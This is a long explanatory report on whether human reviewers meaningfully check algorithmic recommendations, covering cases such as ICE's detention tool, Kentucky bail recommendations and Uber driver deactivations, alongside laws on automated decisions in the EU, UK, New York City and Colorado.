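The March *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected the argument about relevance. UnitedHealth must produce documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and of the medical directors involved in these cases. It must also turn over communications about nH Predict and documents on what it expected to save by buying naviHealth, but not the software's source code. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

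The records could be used to test fairly directly whether the target affected coordinators' decisions. If coordinators approved fewer extra days for equally sick patients after the limit fell from 3% to 1%, it would be hard to argue that the target was merely one measure among several. If their approvals didn't change, UnitedHealth's account would look more credible.

An answer is probably still some way off. In August 2026 the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense, based on a doctrine that can block lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to represent a wider class of patients, and a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027.

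## Immigration officers and judges who must justify disagreement

The Home Office, the British department that runs immigration, says it has no target like naviHealth's for agreeing with an algorithm. Its officials can reject any recommendation from a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), but they have to explain why, which they don't have to do when they accept one. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports this from documents that the campaign group spent a year obtaining through freedom of information requests.

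### What the Home Office documents show

IPIC searches immigration records for people who meet certain conditions and suggests next steps for staff to consider. Managers can narrow the list to suit their priorities. An official then accepts the recommendation if the action seems appropriate and otherwise rejects it. The Home Office has used the tool since 2019 or 2020, and in November 2024 it covered removal cases among about 41,000 asylum seekers, according to Eastern Eye (2024). The government says the tool helps caseworkers decide what to do first.

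The training materials mention recommendations about deportations, immigration bail conditions, and the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay there. Privacy International also noticed that officials have more time to change their decision after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one.

The group asked what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping recommendations when rejecting them takes more work. This worry about the design is reasonable, but the documents don't show how officials behave.

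The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) ruled on whether the Home Office could keep parts of its IPIC documents secret. In the notice, the department said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones, and has a person review every recommendation before a decision that would affect a migrant. It also said that accepting a recommendation has no effect until a member of staff enters the action in the main casework system.

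That last point complicates Privacy International's argument, because accepting a recommendation also creates work. An official who has to do that work might find it quicker to reject the recommendation and write a short explanation, but accepting is clearly easier if a colleague does the work.

The two sides also disagree about what the tool does. The Home Office said IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should look at next, never whether to grant bail or on what conditions. This could be consistent with the training materials, since the tool could suggest reviewing someone's bail conditions without suggesting new ones. But choosing which cases to look at matters to the people in them, especially if the next step is removal.

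The ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation, partly because the user guides supported it. But the ICO was deciding what the department had to disclose, so it did not need to watch caseworkers or measure how long they spent on each recommendation. The ICO's later work on hiring tools showed that an organization can be wrong about how much its reviewers really decide.

In August 2025 Privacy International asked the ICO to examine IPIC itself. According to Computer Weekly, the group's 94-page complaint argued that IPIC and a second tool, used to review electronic monitoring, break privacy law. The group had already won a complaint about the GPS tagging of migrants. The ICO does not appear to have published a decision on the new complaint. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still listed IPIC among the Home Office systems it criticized for secrecy.

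### The American tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used its Risk Classification Assessment since 2013 to help officers decide whether to detain someone while their immigration case continues. The software estimates how likely the person is to flee and how dangerous they are. At first, it could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor.

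ICE gradually removed the tool's lenient options. The tool lost the option of recommending bond in 2015, according to data that the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained and The Intercept (2020) reported. In June 2017, ICE also removed the option of recommending release. An ICE spokesman confirmed this to Reuters but said that staff could still override the tool, according to Above the Law (2018). The tool could then only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, and ICE also changed it to make about two-thirds fewer referrals. It soon recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

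*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* compared officers' decisions just before and just after the risk assessment tool's recommendations suddenly became harsher. The people being arrested had not changed, so officers who judged each person independently should have started overriding the tool much more often. Instead, they followed its detention recommendations almost as often as before, and the share of people they released fell by about half as a result.

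| When | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| First year of use | Recommendations that officers overrode | Nearly 22% |
| After changes in 2014 | Recommendations that officers overrode | 7.6% |
| Just before the 2017 change | Decisions to release | About 10% |
| Just after the 2017 change | Decisions to release | About 5% |
| Fiscal years 2022 and 2023 | Releases after the tool recommended detention | 3.5% |

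The first two figures, from Vice, cover all of the tool's recommendations, so they aren't directly comparable with the last one. The drop from 22% to 7.6% also followed changes to the algorithm, which may have brought its recommendations closer to what officers already wanted to do.

The 2017 change was far too small to triple detentions that year, although Above the Law blamed it for doing so. If officers detain 95% of the people they process instead of 90%, the same number of arrests produces only about 6% more detentions. Any larger increase must have had another cause, such as more arrests. But the change did keep in detention about half of the people whom officers would otherwise have released.

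The last figure in the table comes from an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE. Over two years, the tool recommended detaining 339,478 people and ICE released 11,754 of them, HSToday reported. The tool had rated nearly all of those released as likely to flee, but only 328 as a high risk to public safety. The auditors examined the records of 266 of these releases and found that in 190 (71%), officers and supervisors had not adequately justified the decision. They blamed a lack of oversight and recommended a formal policy for documenting decisions, particularly those that depart from the tool's recommendation.

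Better records would be useful, but the audit sampled only releases. An officer reading it would learn that releasing someone against the tool's advice can prompt an inspector to review the file. That gives officers a reason not to override the tool, even though the auditors were mainly asking for clearer paperwork.

The audit also weakens the idea that having to write reasons kept officers from releasing people, since many officers wrote very little and released people anyway. Overrides may instead have been rare because immigration law requires detention in some cases, and because officers in 2017 could easily have read the removal of the release recommendation as an instruction from their leaders.

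In New York, lawyers sued ICE, arguing that it was in effect following a "no release" policy, and a 2022 settlement required the agency to make individual decisions about detention. In March 2025, the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defense group, told the court that ICE had broken the agreement. They said the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. One release at that rate implies only about 500 decisions. If the allegation is right, a no-release policy would explain the detention rate even if overriding the tool took no effort.

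### Kentucky judges and the fear of a bad release

ICE changed the software and signaled a policy at the same time, so the change can't show how much officers worried about blame. A bail reform in Kentucky gives better evidence.

Kentucky has used a points system to assess defendants awaiting trial since 1976. In the version introduced in March 2011, a score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Judges saw these scores when they made bail decisions. From June 2011, they also received recommendations to be lenient, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. In practice, leniency meant letting the defendant go home without putting up money.

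Economist Alex Albright used this change as a natural experiment, in which people receive different treatment for reasons outside the researcher's control. Consider two defendants with nearly the same score, one just below the cut-off and one just above it. Before June, the judge saw their scores but no recommendation. Afterward, the judge also saw a lenient recommendation for the first defendant. If judges become more lenient toward people like the first defendant but not the second, the recommendation is probably the cause, since judges already had the scores.

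Using Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. If judges had previously been lenient in 40 of 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in 52 to 56. (An earlier draft by Albright (2024) had put the increase at 50%.)

The proposed explanation is that recommendations reduce the blame a judge risks for some mistakes. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the public can see the mistake and blame the judge. If the judge sets bail that a harmless defendant can't afford, the defendant sits in jail and nobody can prove that releasing them would have been safe. A judge worried about blame will therefore tend to be strict. If the file contains a lenient recommendation, the judge can say the release followed the state's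 guidance. The 2024 draft called this "reputational cover."

Albright says only that the results are "consistent with" this explanation. A judge might also follow a recommendation out of respect for the experts who wrote it, or because following it is easiest. But the experiment does show that the recommendation had an effect beyond that of the information in the score.

Recommendations protected Kentucky's judges from blame for leniency. In immigration, the same protection could encourage detention. Before June 2017, an ICE officer who released a low-risk person could point to the tool's recommendation if something went wrong. Afterward, the officer had to take responsibility for going against the tool. Detention had always been the safer choice for the officer, and now the tool recommended it too.

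Other evidence on Kentucky suggests the effect was limited. In the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to an article in The Intercept (2020). But a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools.

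These findings don't necessarily conflict with Albright's, because Albright measured decisions in marginal cases, while the brief looked at how many people were jailed. If a judge waives bail after the reform for a defendant who would have paid it and gone home, the decision counts as lenient but doesn't reduce the jail population. The variation among judges suggests that some cared much less than others about protection from blame, or wanted to set bail anyway.

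### One officer's choice

A hypothetical example shows how these pressures combine. A tool recommends detaining someone, but the officer thinks there is a 70% chance that detention is the wrong decision.

To release the person, the officer has to spend eight minutes writing reasons. There is a one-in-four chance that a supervisor will challenge the release, and answering the challenge would take 20 minutes, so this adds five minutes on average. If the release turns out to be a mistake, the officer will face awkward questions and perhaps a worse reputation. Suppose the officer would give up 100 minutes to avoid that. Since the chance of it is 30%, it adds another 30 minutes, which makes overriding the tool equivalent to 43 minutes of work for the officer.

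The officer doesn't have to give reasons for accepting the recommendation, and the supervisor won't challenge it. If the detention turns out to be a mistake, the officer can say that the tool recommended it, so the blame is only as burdensome as five minutes of work. With a 70% chance of a mistake, the expected burden is 3.5 minutes. Overriding is therefore more burdensome than accepting by the equivalent of 39.5 minutes.

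The officer also wants to get the decision right, and would give up an hour to do so. Overriding raises the chance of a correct decision from 30% to 70%, which is worth 40% of an hour, or 24 minutes, to the officer. That is less than the 39.5 minutes, so a conscientious officer accepts a recommendation they believe is probably wrong.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the tool is wrong and *V* the value the officer places on a correct decision. Let *w* be the time spent writing reasons, *s* the average time spent answering the supervisor, *B* the blame for a bad override and *b* the blame for a bad acceptance. The officer overrides only if:

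*p* × *V* − *w* − *s* − (1 − *p*) × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *b*

With the numbers above, the officer has to be at least 77% sure that the tool is wrong for overriding it to be worthwhile. If overriding and accepting were equally burdensome, anything above 50% would be enough.

| Rule in the invented office | How sure the officer must be that the tool is wrong |
|---|---|
| Reasons, challenges and heavy blame only for overrides | 77% |
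| Reasons for both choices | 73% |
| Reasons and challenges for both choices | 71% |
| Heavy blame for both kinds of mistake, but reasons and challenges only for overrides | 54% |
| Everything equal | 50% |

In this example, blame matters much more than paperwork, but paperwork alone can discourage overrides. If nobody blamed the officer for either kind of mistake, having to write reasons and answer the supervisor's questions would raise the threshold from 50% to 61%.

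A threshold above 50% is sometimes justified. If wrongly releasing someone does more harm than wrongly detaining them, an agency should want its officers to be fairly sure before they override a recommendation to detain. But blame tends to depend on how visible a mistake is, which may have little to do with the harm it does. People can also be blamed heavily for going along with a machine, as the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was, so *b* isn't always small.

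### Why an agency might still want reasons

Asking for reasons gives a detained person's lawyer something to challenge and helps a supervisor check whether two officers are treating similar people alike. It can also reveal a fault in the tool. If officers keep writing that the address records are out of date, someone can fix the records. In the ICE releases with little documentation, an auditor had no good way to tell a careful decision from a careless one.

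Requiring reasons can also protect people from a reviewer's own bias. An officer who distrusts people from one country might follow release recommendations for everyone else but override them for that group. Having to explain each override would make this harder to do and easier to detect.

Some evidence suggests that many overrides are mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. An agency that read only this result might want to make overriding as difficult as possible.

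But the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and to overreact less to dramatic events. Requiring reasons might help a supervisor find these judges, since "the defendant's employer came to court" is a better reason than "serious charge," which the algorithm has probably already counted. However, eight minutes of writing takes as much of a good judge's time as a bad one's, so the requirement will also prevent some overrides that would have improved on the algorithm's recommendation.

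The tool can also be biased. In 2020, the Home Office agreed to withdraw a visa algorithm that discriminated between nationalities, after campaigners threatened to sue. Under IPIC's current rule, an official who agreed with a biased recommendation would not have to write anything, so the tool's bias would be harder to find than the official's own.

### Would reasons for both choices help?

Requiring officers to explain acceptances too lowers the threshold in the invented office only from 77% to 73%, because most of the pressure there comes from blame. It would help more in an office where blame is slight. With no blame at all, it would lower the threshold from 61% to 54%.

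These figures are based on the doubtful assumption that explaining an acceptance takes as long as explaining an override. An officer who agrees with the tool can paste in its summary or write "high flight risk, detention appropriate" in a few seconds, while one who disagrees has to find something the tool missed and describe it. That takes more work, even if the form has the same box for both.

The requirement would also take a lot of staff time. If officers accept 950 of 1,000 recommendations a week, an eight-minute explanation for each acceptance would take about 127 hours, or more than three full-time jobs. Managers would soon look for ways to shorten the task, and the easiest is a menu of standard reasons. Officers would then give a written reason for every decision without thinking any more about the acceptances than before.

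An agency could instead ask for full reasons in a random tenth of acceptances, which would take about 13 hours. This would barely change the officer's incentive to agree, since it adds less than a minute to the average acceptance. Its main use would be to let managers see whether officers had a reason for agreeing. To keep officers from reading only the selected files, the agency would have to select them after the decision, while it could still be corrected.

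Checking cases where officers accepted the tool's recommendation would also help equalize blame for the two kinds of mistake. An agency can't do that just by announcing that it takes both seriously, because needless detentions mostly stay hidden unless someone looks for them. In the two years that ICE's auditors studied, the agency did not release about 328,000 people whom the tool had recommended detaining. A second sample of 266 files, drawn from that group, would show how often officers had properly justified detaining someone.

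## Laws that depend on whether a human took part

The Home Office said that a person reviews every IPIC recommendation before a decision is made. This statement had legal weight because British and EU data protection law applies its strictest rules to decisions made without people. Some American laws on hiring software make a similar distinction.

Adding a reviewer can cost less than complying with a law on automated decisions. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a lenders' trade group, cited one member's estimate when it objected to Colorado's new rules. The member expected to make only 10 to 15 adverse employment decisions a year, and estimated that complying for those alone would take four to six months and cost over $200,000 (AFSA, 2026). A lobby group has reason to pick its worst example, but suppose the figure is right and the law exempts any decision that a person has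 reviewed. At $1 a minute, spending two hours on each of 15 decisions would cost $1,800 a year. The employer would sensibly choose careful review, and the people affected would probably be better off.

The incentive changes at higher volumes. The table assumes that compliance always costs $200,000 and uses the ten-minute and six-second reviews from the earlier invented example.

| Decisions per year | Complying with the law | Ten-minute review | Six-second review |
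|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $200,000 | $150 | $1.50 |
| 20,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| 100,000 | $200,000 | $1 million | $10,000 |

Above 20,000 decisions, real review costs more than complying, but a six-second review is still very cheap. At 100,000 decisions it saves the organization $190,000, provided that regulators accept it. If the fine for a sham review were $1 million, the chance of paying it would have to be at least 19% to cancel out the saving. (In practice compliance would also cost more at high volumes, because more people would ask for explanations.)

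### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring or encouraging a "human in the loop" without asking what that person can do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls this the "MABA-MABA trap," after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at." Adding a person to software doesn't necessarily supply the judgment the software lacks, though the lists make it easy to assume so. A hiring manager who judges candidates well alone may judge them badly with a red score on the screen and hundreds of files to clear.

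The three law professors point out that the law can encourage human review without requiring it. A company may add a person to qualify for lighter rules, reduce its liability, or protect its decisions from challenge, none of which depends on the person catching mistakes.

Crootof and colleagues also list nine roles that a human might have, including correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision, taking responsibility for it, and slowing the process down. The roles need different resources. A person who corrects errors in fraud accusations needs the underlying data and the power to drop a case, while one whose role is to treat the accused with dignity mainly needs time to listen. If a statute says only that a human must be involved, an organization can choose the role that needs the fewest resources.

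The authors disagree with one another about how much to trust algorithms, so their argument doesn't depend on the belief that people make better decisions than algorithms. They recommend regulating the whole system of people and machines, as governments already do for railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

### Article 22 and the Uber drivers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization can make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or EU or national law authorizes them. It must also provide safeguards, such as letting the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision, according to Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the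 GDPR*.

The word "solely" can also determine whether people have a right to an explanation. The GDPR entitles people to information about the logic of automated decisions, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that this right applies only when a decision is solely automated. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticizes that reading and notes that Austria's regulator had taken a broader view in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that adds a real reviewer avoids both the restriction on solely automated decisions and the duty to explain its algorithm.

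In the case before the Amsterdam court, Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber told them the decision was final, and its messages to three of them gave no specific details of what they had allegedly done.

Uber said that people had made these decisions. Its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and a risk team in Krakow then investigated. Uber's protocols required the team to consider facts beyond the software's report, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to van Helden in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

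In principle, requiring two employees to agree to a deactivation was strong protection. If each independently caught 80% of false accusations, the two together would catch 96%. But if neither looked beyond the software's report, the second employee's approval would add no protection.

In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's account and ruled that there had been meaningful human intervention. The ruling may have depended more on procedure than on the quality of the review. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that Dutch civil courts can treat one party's statement as established if the other party doesn't contest it.

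The appeal court was harder to satisfy, and in April 2023 it ruled that Uber had made solely automated decisions about three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome or what qualifications or knowledge they had, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had talked to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

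The court concluded that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be "much more than a purely symbolic act," as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The court did not find that the Krakow team approved accusations without reading them, and the team may have investigated carefully. But Uber had the records and didn't produce enough evidence to show what the employees had done. A company that really investigates fraud before ending someone's livelihood should usually have notes to show a judge.

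The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed the driver before the deactivation, and the driver didn't dispute that, so the court found it plausible that a person had intervened. An interview can reveal an innocent explanation that the software missed, but the court didn't establish how good this one was. A company could easily pass this test with a five-minute call after it had already decided to deactivate the driver.

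Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognized its "robust processes." It added that the rulings concerned only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020. The court also ordered Uber to give the three drivers information about the decisions. In October 2023 Uber incurred a €584,000 penalty for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

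### A much larger fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over other deactivations between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and had temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention."

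Uber has appealed. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and says its policies include human review. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports the Dutch authority's statement that Uber has since stopped the violations.

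The fine concerned decisions made without a human reviewer, so it doesn't show how regulators would punish weak review. It also covered an earlier stage of the process than the 2023 ruling. Even if the Krakow team carefully reviewed every permanent deactivation for fraud, a driver whom the software had temporarily blocked would already have lost income while waiting.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover. A fine this large could encourage other companies to add reviewers, and the easiest response is to add symbolic ones. If regulators punish missing reviewers this heavily and rarely examine weak ones, a company can avoid most of the risk by hiring people to click a button.

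The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would rewrite Article 22, turning the right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It would also state that companies may do so even if a human could have decided instead. This would give companies less reason to involve a person or to pretend that one was involved.

### SCHUFA and the score behind the decision

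The algorithm and the person who makes the decision can also be in different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA could say that it hadn't refused anyone, and the bank could say that one of its employees had made the decision.

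In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a person's credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a bank relies heavily on the score. Without this ruling, people scored by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, would have had little protection. A human took part in the bank's decision, so Article 22 might not have covered it, and the bank couldn't have explained how SCHUFA calculated the score.

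The ruling makes a weak reviewer less useful as legal cover, because the bank employee's involvement doesn't automatically take the score outside Article 22. But someone still has to decide what counts as relying heavily on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. That rate can't show whether the employees just copied the score, so a court would need to know what else they considered.

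The same problem arises under the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an organization can meet the Act's oversight duties and still make a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It bases this on SCHUFA and on how unclear the oversight duties are. A bank could train an employee to supervise its software, as the Act requires, and still break the GDPR if that employee simply followed the score.

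### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but changed the rules on automated decisions in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organizations now have more freedom to automate decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health records, but they must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

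The new wording makes it harder to claim that one click is enough. But *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the Act is too vague about what "meaningful" requires and still gives firms an incentive to add a human, because doing so may take a decision outside the safeguards.

The paper's example is a system that relies on human judgment only when the model's prediction is uncertain. Suppose a lender's model handles 1,000 applications and sends the 100 most uncertain to an employee, who decides them without seeing a prediction. For each of the other 900, the employee sees the prediction and can approve it in a second. This may be the best use of staff time. But if the 900 approvals are rubber stamps, 90% of the decisions may still be solely automated, even though the lender can truthfully say that a person handled every application. High-confidence predictions can also be wrong, and nobody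 would be checking them for mistakes.

The ICO's draft guidance adds some detail. Organizations may also have less incentive to evade the Act than Article 22, because the Act gives them more freedom to automate.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, leaves more of the judgment to employers. It covers "automated employment decision tools," software that scores, classifies or recommends people for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses one must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

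The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decisions. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgment.

Suppose an employer gives 40% of the weight to a software score, 30% to an interview and 30% to a work sample. The law applies because the score counts most. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 33% and 34%, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, and the employer may not need an audit. The software and its effect on candidates could stay almost the same.

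Few employers use weights this explicit. A recruiter may see a score next to each résumé and form a general impression. The employer then decides whether the score mattered more than anything else. If it concludes that "our recruiters make the decisions," it doesn't have to file that conclusion with the city or publish its reasons. Edelman found that employers helped define compliance with civil rights law, and the definition here makes it easy for them to do the same.

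For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required information. The students found bias audits posted by 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates posted by 13 (3.3%).

These low rates don't prove that the other employers were evading the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, or may have used one in a way the law doesn't cover. Others may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. The 18 audits would mean that 60% of employers with covered tools had met the posting requirement if 30 of the 391 employers had such tools, but 6% if 300 did. The researchers called this problem "null compliance," because a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law or wasn't subject to it.

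The audits that employers did publish may also make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most frequently selected group, so if a tool selects 20% of women and 25% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. The tools may have been fairly even-handed, but an employer that received a bad result could also decide that its recruiters had the final say after all and that it didn't need to publish anything.

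The city could have resolved some of this by asking employers how they used their tools. The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints. The department had received two in about two years. Operators at the city's 311 information line misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

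The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. That suggests noncompliance explains some of the low posting rates, but the auditors' cases are only potential violations because whether a company broke the law depends partly on how its recruiters used the scores.

A rejected applicant who receives no notice has little basis for a complaint, because they can't tell whether the employer used no software, used it lightly or broke the law. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost about $546,500. But there were only two complaints in two years, so an employer might reasonably expect to pay nothing.

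### Colorado's presumption

On May 14, 2026, Colorado's governor signed the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (ADMT Act), replacing a 2024 AI discrimination law that had not taken effect. The new law is narrower and focuses on transparency, according to Byte Back (2026). It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, in areas such as access to jobs and education. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) says organizations must give people "specific notices and post-Adverse Outcome disclosures."

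Colorado's law covers technology "that is used to Materially Influence" a decision, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The output has to be a "non-de minimis factor," meaning more than a trivial one. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that this threshold is much lower than in California, where technology is covered only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer may avoid the law in New York by giving the score slightly less weight than the interview, but a score with a third of the weight would almost certainly count in Colorado.

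Under the state's rules, which the attorney general adopted on November 19, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it gives something like a score or recommendation about a person and the organization using the tool looks at it before or while deciding (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). If a recruiter saw the score, the employer has to show that it didn't materially influence the decision.

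In one example from the rules, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores while choosing whom to hire. The employer could probably overcome it, "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review." If the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has nothing with which to rebut the presumption.

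To rebut the presumption, an employer can offer evidence that the manager carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output." It can also show that the manager had enough time, the authority to conduct a separate review and the expertise to do it well. These are close to Kasneci and Kasneci's conditions for real review and to what the Amsterdam court found missing at Uber. The rules don't prescribe a form of record, but some forms would be much more convincing than others.

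| What the employer wants to show | Records that would help | Records that would help much less |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Dated interview notes and a graded work sample | A box marked "reviewed" |
| Enough time | Calendar entries and a manageable caseload | A log of 90 rejections in an hour |
| Authority | A written policy and past decisions that departed from the ranking | A senior job title |
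| Expertise | Experience in the work the candidate would do | An hour of training on the software |

An employer can also point to a decision that went against the software. This is useful evidence, but it could tempt a company to reject a few recommendations just to have examples. An earlier draft applied the presumption only if the outcome was consistent with the software's output, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*.

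The manager from the ICO's report, who read the green candidates' applications and glanced at the red ones, would have trouble rebutting the presumption in Colorado. Suppose 400 people apply and the manager interviews 12. The interview notes might rebut the presumption for those 12, but the other 388 were rejected mostly on their scores. Spending ten minutes on each of them would take about 65 hours.

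If the employer instead accepted that the law applies, it would have to send each rejected candidate a disclosure within 30 days explaining what the tool did. Anyone who asked for a human review would have to get one within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" with it. If 2% of the 388 asked and each review took an hour, the reviews would take about eight hours in total. Once the disclosure system was set up, complying could be much cheaper than proving that the software didn't matter. That weakens the incentive to invent a reviewer, although the lenders' $200,000 estimate suggests that the setup could be expensive for a company that makes few decisions.

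The presumption also burdens careful employers. A manager who interviewed every candidate and ignored the scores now needs records to prove it, and some companies may respond by hiding the scores from their managers. That could be good if the managers then judge candidates for themselves. Hiding the scores wouldn't help if the software had already removed most of the applicants. The August draft also covered tools that screen what the decision-maker sees.

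Employers are still the first to judge whether the law applies. An employer that convinces itself its reviews are thorough may send no disclosures, and the candidates it rejects may never learn that they were scored. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so candidates can't sue under it. Companies also have 60 days to fix a violation. But if the attorney general investigates, an employer without records is in a much worse position than it would be in New York.

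An investigation is unlikely to test this soon. The rules are adopted but not yet final, and Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in court. A court order bars Colorado from enforcing the law until two weeks after the judge rules.

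## Promises of human review and public acceptance

Under Colorado's rules, an employer may have to prove that a manager really judged each candidate. Maryland also requires an assurance of human review, in its case on every speed camera ticket mailed to a driver. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Speed Monitoring Systems* (2024), the ticket must include a police officer's signed statement that the vehicle was speeding, based on an inspection of the recorded images. An officer's sworn certificate also counts as evidence in court.

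In 2012 Baltimore had 83 speed cameras and fined drivers $40 for going at least 12 miles per hour over the limit. The contractor, Xerox State and Local Solutions, said it put each potential ticket through two checks before an officer reviewed it. That April, Daniel Doty, a local lawyer, received a ticket for driving at 38 miles per hour in a 25 zone. *City issued speed camera ticket to motionless car* (Calvert, 2012) reports that the two photos on the ticket showed his car waiting at a red light with its brake lights on. A video showed traffic passing on the cross street while Doty's car stood still.

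### What the officers could check

Police said that a single officer typically reviewed 1,000 to 1,200 tickets a day (Broadwater and Calvert, 2012, *Some Baltimore Speed Cameras Shuttered After Errors*). Reviewing 1,200 tickets in an eight-hour shift would leave 24 seconds for each, but the officers apparently took less. Baltimore's inspector general later found that two officers each spent about three hours a day on a combined 2,500 tickets, or roughly nine seconds per ticket, and called this inadequate. The source for this finding is *Baltimore, Maryland Inspector General Blasts Lack Of Camera Oversight*, on TheNewspaper.com, a site critical of traffic cameras.

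A reviewer can notice in nine seconds that a car isn't moving, but most wrong speed readings are harder to see. Xerox blamed some of them on large trucks, whose flat backs can confuse the radar. A truck looks much the same in a photo whether it is going 25 or 38 mph. To check the speed, a reviewer has to work out how far the vehicle traveled between two time-stamped photos and divide by the time. Reporters at the *Baltimore Sun* did this by measuring pavement markings, which Calvert described to IRE, an organization for investigative journalists, as a "Eureka!" moment.

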